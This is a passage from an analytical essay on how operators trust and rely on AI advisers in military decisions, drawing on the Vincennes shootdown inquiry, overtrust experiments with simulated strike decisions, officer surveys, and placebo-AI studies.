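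In their other example, from 1 July 2025, Army strategists on a basic course had to develop US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, and nobody raised Taiwan. It did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's responses. The lead facilitator said students had tended to overlook Taiwan since it became less prominent in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, meaning that it cannot infer an explanation for something without precedent. One omission by one model is weak evidence for so broad a claim, especially since the students omitted the same thing. The exercise is better evidence that the students and the software shared a blind spot. Both worked from the same scenario, so the software was poorly suited to catching what the scenario left out.

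The same exercise also counts against a simple anchoring explanation. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the one the machine first recommended, so they could depart from its answer on a point they had thought about, even though they missed a subject that was also absent from the machine's advice.

### What happens after an operator agrees

A person who reviews a label often has to approve or reject it before going on, as analysts do with Maven's detections, and this step might affect their next decision. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, argue that existing accounts of situation awareness and recognition-primed decisions lack evidence on how classifying something affects later judgements. They ran an online experiment with 192 people, 43 of them students at a graduate school for military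 officers and 149 paid online workers.

Participants acted as imagery analysts and looked at 21 pictures in which a simulated AI had marked and counted objects. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI, which meant it would mark the image for faster processing in future. The researchers varied the time for this rating from 5 to 35 seconds and counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

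| Time for the rating | Agreed with the AI, when asked | Delegated after agreeing or disagreeing | Delegated after only acknowledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 71% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| 10 seconds | 85% | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| 15 seconds | 62% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| 20 seconds | 68% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| 25 seconds | 86% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| 30 seconds | 83% | 62.1% | 59.4% |
| 35 seconds | 79% | 55.8% | 52.6% |

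People who had stated a judgement delegated more often than those who had not at six of the seven timings, by about 5 percentage points at most and 2.6 on average. At 20 seconds they delegated slightly less often, although the abstract describes the effect as consistent. Humr and Canan report no significance test for these gaps, and the two groups were made up of different people, so chance could account for some of the difference.

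They are more interested in a puzzle about probability. If people who merely acknowledge the advice silently agree or disagree with it anyway, then asking them to say so should make no difference. The overall chance of delegating should be

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)

At five seconds this gives 0.710 × 0.597 + 0.290 × 0.139, or 46.4 percent, against the 41.2 percent of the group that never had to answer. Humr and Canan account for the gap with quantum probability, a branch of mathematics borrowed from physics. In this approach, a person who hasn't answered is in an undecided state, and answering resolves it. In its simplest form, the model adds a term to the right-hand side:

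2√[P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) × P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)] × cos *θ*

The angle *θ* is not measured independently, so the modeller can choose it to fit the gap. At five seconds, a cos *θ* of about −0.2 fits. The fit describes the difference but doesn't establish what caused it. A more ordinary explanation is that people who have just said "agree" want to be consistent.

The agreement rates may matter more to an armed force than the gaps. The simulated AI was right 48 percent of the time, yet participants who had to answer agreed with it about 76 percent of the time on average. Even if they accepted every correct label, they must also have accepted more than half of the wrong ones. They didn't know the AI's accuracy, the pictures were ambiguous, and their answers had no consequences, so analysts at work might be more careful. But a record that a person approved each label would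 be weak evidence that anyone had caught the errors.

Operators made all of these judgements after seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is the fullest account of how the USS *Vincennes* came to shoot down Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what its Aegis combat system recorded with what the crew remembered.

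The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian flights also used, and intelligence had warned of action over the holiday weekend. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the control room. The crew fired seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the aircraft.

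| Distance from the ship, in nautical miles | What the Aegis system recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | A transponder code of the type civilian aircraft use | An operator entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 34 | The same code; 6,160 feet and climbing | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 20 | 10,000 feet and climbing | One operator recalled that the aircraft had begun to descend |
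| 15 | 11,000 feet and climbing | Another recalled 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet, climbing, at 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalled 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have answered the signal. Another crew member then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the call.

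Kahn and colleagues' view that the crew rejected correct machine output explains why accurate data aboard the ship didn't save the airliner. Fogarty also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information. But the inquiry contradicts Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had identified a civilian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system held an altitude, a speed and a transponder code, and the crew had entered the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14".

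The best evidence for something like algorithm aversion comes from the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. He told the inquiry that the data meant nothing to him because he "reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. But he didn't look at the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing, so he doesn't seem to have compared the machine with his colleagues and judged it less trustworthy.

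Others think the crew misread the data because they expected an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported it that way when the inquiry came out. Unlike the first reading, this one explains why operators reported the opposite of what was on their screens. Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". The tactical information coordinator, who passed on reports about the track, seems to have unconsciously fitted the evidence to an attack once he was sure the track was an F-14.

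In Klein's terms, the crew's second look failed to correct the first judgement. A crew that thinks it has recognised an attacking fighter expects the aircraft to descend, so the steady climb should have made them doubt the identification. Instead, several of them came to believe it was descending. Expectations can expose a mistake only if people notice that what they see differs from what they expected, and under enough stress the expectation may change what they perceive. An adviser that displays a wrong label as highly certain could create the same risk, even if the correct raw data is on the next screen.

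US Department of Defense investigators also offered a simpler explanation for part of the error. The coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or others may have heard his ranges as altitudes. Memory is another source of doubt, because the 7,800 feet that one supervisor recalled matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was already falling. The investigators also could not recover the console actions of Rogers and two senior officers, so it is uncertain what their consoles were showing.

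*Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993), a report for system designers, lists the case under the heading "An uninformative interface", which suggests why nobody senior caught the mistake. The large screens in front of Rogers could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its current altitude, which someone had to read from a line of characters on a smaller display. Rogers had his large screen set to show the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. Crowe recommended that the Navy examine a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

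The misreading account fits the tapes best, and the display helps explain why the error spread. It is less clear that a correct picture would have changed the outcome. On the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was a regular pilgrim flight. The captain judged it no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass and how little an F-14 could do against ships. He may have made the right decision without settling what the aircraft was. His ship was also not in the middle of a gunfight.

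The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed on this point. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it. He argued that the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crowe thought the captain would probably have judged the risk of an attack high enough to fire even with correct altitude reports, while Crist thought he might not have.

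## How operators perceive the adviser itself

The air-threat adviser on the *Vincennes* judged his sources instead of checking the information. People who work with an AI adviser similarly judge the adviser whenever they have no time or means to check its output.

Operators' view of the adviser has at least four parts. *Competence* is how good they think it is at the task. *Role* is the position they give it, such as a tool like the radar, a subordinate who reports and takes orders, or a teammate whose objections count. *Likeness to a person* includes a face, a voice or a conversational manner, and the human-like mind that people infer from these features. *Agreement in values* is the belief that the adviser ranks outcomes as they would, for instance when deciding how many soldiers to risk to spare civilians.

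An operator can find an adviser useful without trusting its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell et al., 2025), a US Air Force Academy cadet called a robot adviser "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Questionnaires can mix different views of an adviser. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats perceived alignment as related to trust but distinct from it, but its statements range from whether the system "prefers a different outcome than I do" to whether it "understands things as a human would", which is closer to perceived human likeness.

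Only perceived competence is a belief about accuracy. The other three can raise or lower operators' reliance on the adviser even when its accuracy doesn't change.

### Competence without a track record

An operator who thinks the adviser is better at the task has a good reason to switch when they disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers and the errors are independent. Let *h* be the chance that the operator is right and *c* the chance, in the operator's view, that the adviser is right. When they disagree, the adviser is right with probability

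*c*(1 − *h*) / [*c*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *c*)]

This is above one half whenever *c* is greater than *h*. An operator who estimates their own accuracy at 60 percent and the adviser's at 80 percent gets 73 percent, and should usually switch. The reasoning is sound, but *c* is only an impression until someone has measured the adviser on similar cases.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when that impression is badly wrong. They studied 135 undergraduates and 423 American adults recruited online, none of whom took part as soldiers. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one bearing a mark for "enemy" or "civilian". One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, rated their confidence, received a robot's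 answer, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

They did this twelve times. The robot agreed in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of who was right. In its opening speech, the robot said it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was correct.

| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
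| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on firing that their first answer implied | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Holbrook and colleagues summarise the loss in accuracy as about 20 percent. It was 18 percentage points in one experiment and 24 in the other, counting only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. The loss over all rounds was roughly half as large, because people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed. In the rounds with a disagreement, the online group did worse than coin-tossing. The undergraduates would have done best to ignore the robot, since their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time and its random objections were therefore correct only about 28 percent of the time.

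Participants seem to have followed the robot because they thought it was good at the task. The online group rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who perceived a larger gap changed their answers more often. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred to it more. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

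The participants' deference was understandable. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them to begin with (about 49 on a 100-point scale, against 66 for undergraduates who kept theirs), and a second opinion should count most when confidence is low. They also had little chance of noticing that the robot's advice was random. An adviser that was right 85 percent of the time would have disagreed with a typical undergraduate in about four of the twelve rounds, compared with six for the random one. The experimenters had supplied the mistaken premise that a machine built to process images would be good at judging these.

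An armed force gives operators a similar first impression when it issues a new adviser. That impression should be right more often, because a fielded system has presumably passed some tests. But the tests may not have covered the place or season in which the operator first uses it.

Perceived competence also affected participants' confidence. Their confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement carried no information. More reassuringly, participants gave up the answer "civilian" less readily than the answer "enemy", so faulty advice might be less likely to persuade people to strike than to hold back. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real target identification and call for tests with military and police personnel.

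### A face and a voice

A human-like adviser could increase reliance for reasons unrelated to how often it is right. People may infer from a face or a fluent voice that the adviser understands, and they may find it awkward to overrule something that appears to look at them and objects.

Holbrook and colleagues varied the robot's appearance while keeping its feedback random. For the undergraduates, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall either stood in the room or appeared as a projection of the same size. They rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projection but didn't follow it more. The online participants, who each worked with one of three versions, changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9 percent with a talking machine that had no body or face, and 65.1 percent when the same machine gave its answers in a text box.

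The small difference therefore seems to come from conversation rather than from a human shape. But the three versions seemed similarly human, scoring 2.61, 2.54 and 2.30 on a five-point scale of human-likeness, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a large difference in perceived likeness.

Civilian research is mixed on whether human-like features make people trust or rely on a machine more. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which such features made people trust a driverless car more, and a robot study in which likeness to a person was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. But in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), giving a panel of AI advisers a human-like appearance made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the feature fits the task. A face,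 for example, may seem irrelevant to reading aerial photographs but relevant to judging someone's intentions.

If that is right, a language model that discusses an adversary's intent in fluent sentences carries more of this risk, even without a face, than yellow boxes on a drone feed, which carry little.

### When officers know the precision

Holbrook's participants had to guess how good the robot was. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gave officers that information and asked how much they would trust the system. The study is a conjoint experiment, a method for separating the effects of many features at once. The researcher describes an imaginary product by a list of attributes and picks the level of each attribute at random. Respondents rate the product as a whole. Because the levels are random, descriptions with high precision are on average the same in every other respect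 as descriptions with low precision. Any difference in their ratings can then be put down to precision:

effect of a level = average rating with that level − average rating with the comparison level

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports usable survey answers from nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. In October 2023, each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions covered nine attributes: the technology's platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, and contribution to the mission, the civilians killed, the soldiers saved, who regulates it, and which other country has it. Lushenko converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

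| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Collecting intelligence rather than making strikes | +0.07 |
| Precision | Maximum rather than moderate | +0.11 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous rather than shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Oversight | International regulation rather than none | +0.09 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level rather than 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Mission | High contribution rather than medium | +0.05 |

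Maximum precision changed the average rating by less than half a step on the five-point scale, while the highest civilian death toll changed it by more than one step. Full autonomy lowered trust most when the system carried out strikes, but officers also trusted a manually operated system less than one with shared control. Average trust was nearly the same under international regulation (0.67) and American regulation (0.66). The platform and the other countries using the technology had no clear effect.

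Officers do respond to accuracy when someone states it, but a real display either omits the precision next to the label or shows a figure from a test under different conditions. The ratings also varied with factors that don't affect accuracy, such as the system's purpose. The more serious consequences of a wrong strike justify a higher threshold for acting, but not a lower estimate of the system's accuracy. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers seem to have rated something broader, including whether they approved of the results.

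The study has two further limits. The officers read about a system but never saw one make a mistake. The scenario also described an "AI-enabled military technology" with a platform and a casualty count, which sounds more like a weapon than an adviser, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making.

Lushenko also gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023. The cadets trusted the technology more than the war college officers did and accepted less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. A study that recruits only cadets may therefore overstate how readily their future commanders would trust a less accurate adviser.

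### Who directs whom

The role operators give an AI adviser affects their reliance on it by determining what they do with its output. People check a tool's reading against other instruments, ask a subordinate what a report is based on, and consider a teammate's objection. The role also determines whether the operator or the adviser acts last. An operator who only consults the adviser can still discard a bad answer, but one who lets it act discovers the error after the action has been taken.

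In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how willing 121 civilians in the United States and Britain were to use chatbots for different kinds of tasks. Participants first read advice from three chatbots on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They then chose which of the three, if any, they would use for new tasks. They refused all three in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult the chatbot, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the cleanest because it used the same six situations. The chatbots hadn't become less accurate, so participants were reacting to losing the final check on what the chatbot did.

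Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke contrast two kinds of military team in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast. In a "centaur", a human directs machines, while in a "minotaur", a machine directs humans. The three think minotaurs are the more likely future.

A job description does not always make clear whether software advises an analyst or directs the analyst's work. Software that chooses which detections an analyst reviews, and in what order, already directs part of that work, even though the analyst has the authority to reject every label.

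*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment on these roles at the same two war colleges. Officers read about AI used either on the battlefield or for strategy, under either human or machine oversight, while a comparison group read a version without these details. They then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it. Trust was lowest for strategic AI under machine oversight, 18.8 percent below the comparison group. For strategic AI under human oversight, it was 10.5 percent below.

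By contrast, officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight, the minotaur, about 6.5 percent more than the comparison group supported its version, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare that the Army and Navy have built their plans on.

Officers can approve of an AI adviser they don't trust if trust and approval concern different things. An officer may doubt that a system works well and still want it, because an enemy's version would be faster than any human staff. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that senior officers who approve a system consider it accurate. The officer who approves a system usually isn't the one who has to use it, and operators who are ordered to use it may rely on it without trusting it.

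### A robot's moral advice

Many command decisions depend partly on values, such as how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians. Operators have less reason to check each recommendation if they believe the adviser weighs these values as they would. If they think a machine cannot weigh values at all, they have a reason to ignore its recommendations, even when its data are good.

Tossell and colleagues studied 62 cadets, on average 19 years old, in a strategy course at the US Air Force Academy. The cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

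At the end, each cadet faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after reading their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant letting civilians die. They chose a third time after reading a recommendation to minimise civilian deaths instead, even though more soldiers would die.

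The first recommendation changed the choice of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one, or just under half of each group. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 ended with their original choice. About a third of all 62 cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one, and only one cadet finished with a choice that protected them less.

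The cadets wrote about the two kinds of adviser differently. One wrote of the robot, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody doubted that the human adviser was capable of moral reasoning, though one cadet called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was. Yet these differences barely showed in the cadets' choices. Those who changed their choice usually cited the content of the advice, such as an option having the fewest deaths. Cadets openly deferred to the adviser in no more than 8 percent of explanations.

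Tossell and colleagues' groups of 41 and 21 cadets were too small to establish their conclusion that a robot can sway moral decisions as effectively as a person. A true difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Experiments that put a human or a machine label on the same advice test this more directly. The advice also came in writing, so the robot's face and voice played no part when the cadets made their decisions.

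They also describe the return to the first choice as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after being led away from them. A simpler explanation, that many cadets moved towards whichever recommendation they had read last, fits the figures about as well. The study can't separate these explanations because every cadet read the two recommendations in the same order and no group answered three times without advice. Under either explanation, months of work with an adviser did not make cadets hold to its moral advice.

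### Medics and an AI with their priorities

If people rely more on an adviser that shares their values, a developer could try to build one that does. That is the idea behind In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The programme starts from the premise that there is "often no single right answer" in combat or medical triage, and that two experienced leaders may decide differently (DARPA, 2022). Accuracy is hard to define in such cases, but a developer can still measure how closely a system's choices match a particular person's.

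The work began with triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes test scenarios in which a person's answers show a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. These answers form a profile, and a language model must then choose as someone with that profile would. To test whether this match matters, DARPA planned to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one and a human, without revealing which was which, and ask which they would delegate to. Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations* describes this design.

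*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes trials that British and American researchers ran in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The researchers recorded each participant's priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These included whether to treat a victim before an injured attacker, how to weigh the length of a life against its quality, and whether to favour someone from a similar military background when injuries were comparable. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

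Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that its aligned systems earned higher trust ratings than unaligned ones in the first phase of the American programme, but Kitware built those systems. Hiding the AI's identity is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it means the trials can't show whether medics would hand over the same decisions to something they knew was a machine.

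Park and colleagues' experiment with civilians suggests that an adviser may share a person's values in two separate ways, in what it recommends and in the reasons it gives. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. A second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about, and a third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option. When asked which they would consult, participants chose the third in 40 percent of cases, the first in 31 percent and the second in 29 percent. They no longer preferred the third when choosing an adviser for the new tasks.

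The researchers inferred each participant's preferred option from a values questionnaire and never asked participants for their own decisions. Some who seemed to welcome a contrary view may actually have agreed with it.

### Similar judgement, similar errors

An operator may reason that an adviser which usually decides as he or she does must be reliable. The inference is partly valid. Suppose again that there are only two possible answers. If the operator is right with probability *h*, and the two disagree in a proportion *d* of cases, then

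*h* − *d* ≤ adviser's accuracy ≤ *h* + *d*

because exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If an officer who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with the adviser in one case out of ten, the adviser is right between 70 and 90 percent of the time. A beginner who is right 60 percent of the time and disagrees with it in one case out of twenty has an adviser that is right at most 65 percent of the time. To the beginner it may feel like the better of the two, since it so rarely seems wrong.

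Similarity is therefore evidence that the adviser is reliable only if the person judging it is reliable. It also limits what the adviser can contribute. Even if the beginner and this adviser settled every disagreement correctly, together they could not exceed 65 percent accuracy.

People and AI share some errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found across ten datasets that people deciding on their own often made the same choice as the AI when the AI was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and language models on judgements about AI safety, in areas such as bias. Groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time and a model 65.3 percent, but they missed different items, and someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78 percent. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between two models from different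 companies. A second AI may therefore be a poorer check on the first than a person is, though the AI's help in this study changed people's accuracy by only a few points in either direction.

Operators may fail to discount agreement between similar sources. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several kinds of input and showed participants its conclusion from each kind. The final advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not these conclusions agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when the conclusions agreed, and caught fewer of its errors.

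For the medics, it matters whether the AI copies only their priorities or also their assessments of injuries. Two medics can both put the number of lives saved first and still disagree about which casualty is bleeding internally. An AI that shared a medic's priorities but assessed the injuries independently could catch mistakes while working towards the same ends. One that learned from the medic's past decisions might copy the misreadings as well as the priorities, and the medic would find it agreeable for both reasons. A trial that measures only whether medics would delegate cannot distinguish these two systems.

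## What operators expect before they use the adviser

Most operators form an opinion of an AI before they use it, unlike the medics in the British and American trials, who judged one by decisions they had just seen. An analyst who opens Maven for the first time has probably heard colleagues praise it or complain about it, read how many targets it helped to strike, and used a chatbot at home. These experiences give the analyst some idea of how often the software will be wrong, and on what kind of case. That idea can last a long time if the analyst seldom learns which labels were right.

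### Where expectations come from

People form expectations of a system from what others tell them, from reasoning about how it works, and from using it, according to *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019).

Before operators use an adviser, they learn about it from its reputation, its test results and reports from other units, all of them incomplete. A test score gives an overall error rate but usually not the conditions in which errors are most common. A colleague's story about a mislabelled truck describes the conditions of one error, but the operator cannot tell from it how often the adviser makes errors.

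Everyday chatbot use gives operators first-hand experience, but of a different system from the adviser. An officer who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may expect similar trouble from a vision model, which is more likely to fail because snow covers a vehicle it learned to recognise in summer. An officer who gets good results from a chatbot with routine memos may expect too much from its assessment of enemy intent.

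Operators fill the remaining gaps with general beliefs about machines, which the word "AI" alone can trigger. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people thought the same system was more complex and more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was given a label such as "computer". For some uses, they also thought the system labelled "AI" was less fair and trusted it less. When Leffrang and Mueller presented an ordinary statistical model as AI, the label changed people's opinion of the model but not how far they followed its advice.

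### High expectations and all-or-nothing ones

The *perfect-automation schema* is the belief that a machine either works without error or is broken. People who hold it apply it to machines that are new to them. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure it, in which people rate their agreement with general statements about automated systems. Some statements cover how well such systems perform, for instance whether they rarely make mistakes, and others cover what a mistake would mean, for instance whether a system that makes one is broken. The questionnaire scores the two sets separately because a person can have high expectations without thinking in all-or-nothing terms.

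Suppose one officer on the warship expects the adviser to be right about 95 percent of aircraft and to make the occasional error. Another is 90 percent sure that the adviser never errs, but allows a 10 percent chance that it is broken and no better than a coin toss. This officer's expectation for the next label is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Both officers would answer "95 percent" if a survey asked how accurate the adviser is. But suppose it now gets five aircraft right in a row, as an adviser with a true accuracy of 95 percent would do 77 percent of the time. The officer who expects occasional errors has no reason to change the estimate. For the other officer, the probability that the adviser is flawless rises to

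0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵) = 0.997

and the expected accuracy of the next label rises to 99.8 percent. This officer now has almost no reason to check anything. One wrong label would rule out the flawless adviser and bring the expectation down to 50 percent. All-or-nothing thinking is best known for this collapse of trust after an error, but it also produces too much confidence beforehand.

Researchers cannot distinguish between these officers with a single question about expected accuracy. The experiments described below mostly used questions of that kind, so they show how high people's expectations were, but not whether those expectations were all-or-nothing.

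### One chatbot, three descriptions

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectations by changing what people hear about a system without changing the system itself. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) did this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. Their 310 participants, none of whom took part as soldiers, spent about half an hour using a mental health support chatbot. Beforehand, the researchers told each participant either that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it was manipulative.

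About half of the participants talked to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The rest talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Participants then rated their chatbot from 1 to 7.

| What participants heard | Trustworthy: GPT-3 | Trustworthy: ELIZA | Effective advice: GPT-3 | Effective advice: ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 1.83 | 4.52 | 1.26 |
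| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 | 3.65 | 1.24 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 | 3.58 | 1.09 |

Participants who were told GPT-3 was caring trusted it more than those told it was manipulative, by a large margin of about 0.8 standard deviations. For ELIZA, the description made no significant difference. Participants strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, and the descriptions did not make up for that. Prior beliefs seem to matter most when the output is plausible and hard to check, as an assessment of enemy intent often is.

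People believed a favourable description of a chatbot more readily than an unfavourable one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 percent of those told that the chatbot was caring came to believe it, compared with 44 percent of those told that it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) puts the second figure at 24 percent, but in both accounts most of that group did not believe what they were told.

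The same program produced different output because a language model responds to the user's tone. When people thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and its replies grew more negative during the conversation. MIT News also describes users who thought it cared and the model reinforcing each other's positive tone, but the paper's supplementary figures give this less support, since those users' messages did not become measurably more positive. An analyst who distrusts a language model might similarly ask it worse questions and get worse answers.

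GPT-3 is now an old model, and the participants rated the chatbot without having to act on its advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) studied reliance by testing whether messages about language models change how people respond to correct and consistent explanations, and reported "nuanced effects". Its design is too different to count as a replication of the effect on trust.

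### An AI that wasn't there

Other researchers have told participants that an AI is helping them when there is no AI, much as a medical trial gives some patients a placebo. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who thought an AI was adapting word puzzles to their bodily signals expected to do better and still believed afterwards that it had helped, but they made no fewer errors.

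Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, tried to create low expectations as well as high ones. Of 64 civilians in a laboratory, 31 read that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance. The other 33 read that it had made performance worse and was unreliable and risky. All 64 then identified letters shown for a twentieth of a second. In half of the trials, an AI was supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress levels.

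Participants estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 of 200 answers right with the supposed AI and 130 without it. Their actual performance barely differed. They were right 90.1 percent of the time with the supposed AI and 89.4 percent without it, and took 604 milliseconds to answer with it and 611 without it.

Kloft and colleagues explain this small gain with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then answers. A lower threshold would have made people faster but less accurate. These participants became slightly faster and slightly more accurate, which fits with them gathering evidence faster, and they may have done so by concentrating harder.

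The negative description did not reliably lower expectations, and Kloft and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards expecting AI to help. But their groups were too small to rule out an effect. People who read the negative description rated their expected performance about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a full point.

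Their online replication suggests that some people had not understood the warning. All 90 participants read the negative description and answered questions about it, but only 46 had to answer correctly before continuing. The others expected 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to understand the text expected only about 3 more, which is not reliably different from zero, although they still thought they would be faster. If an armed force gives operators a page of known limitations, those who understand it may similarly expect less help from the AI than those who click past it.

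The most recent of these placebo studies found an effect only on expectations. Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, and told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. Expected performance averaged about 5.6 on a seven-point scale before the rounds with the supposed AI, and 3.6 before the round with the plain mouse. The error rate was between 8 and 9 percent in every round, and speed, workload and rated usability did not change significantly either. This does not contradict the tiny gain in the letter task, because an experiment with 28 people would probably miss an effect of that size.

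Participants in these studies never received advice that they could accept or reject. Experiments with a placebo mouse therefore cannot test the main risk for an armed force, which is that an operator who expects good advice will check it less.

### Preparing people for an AI that is often wrong

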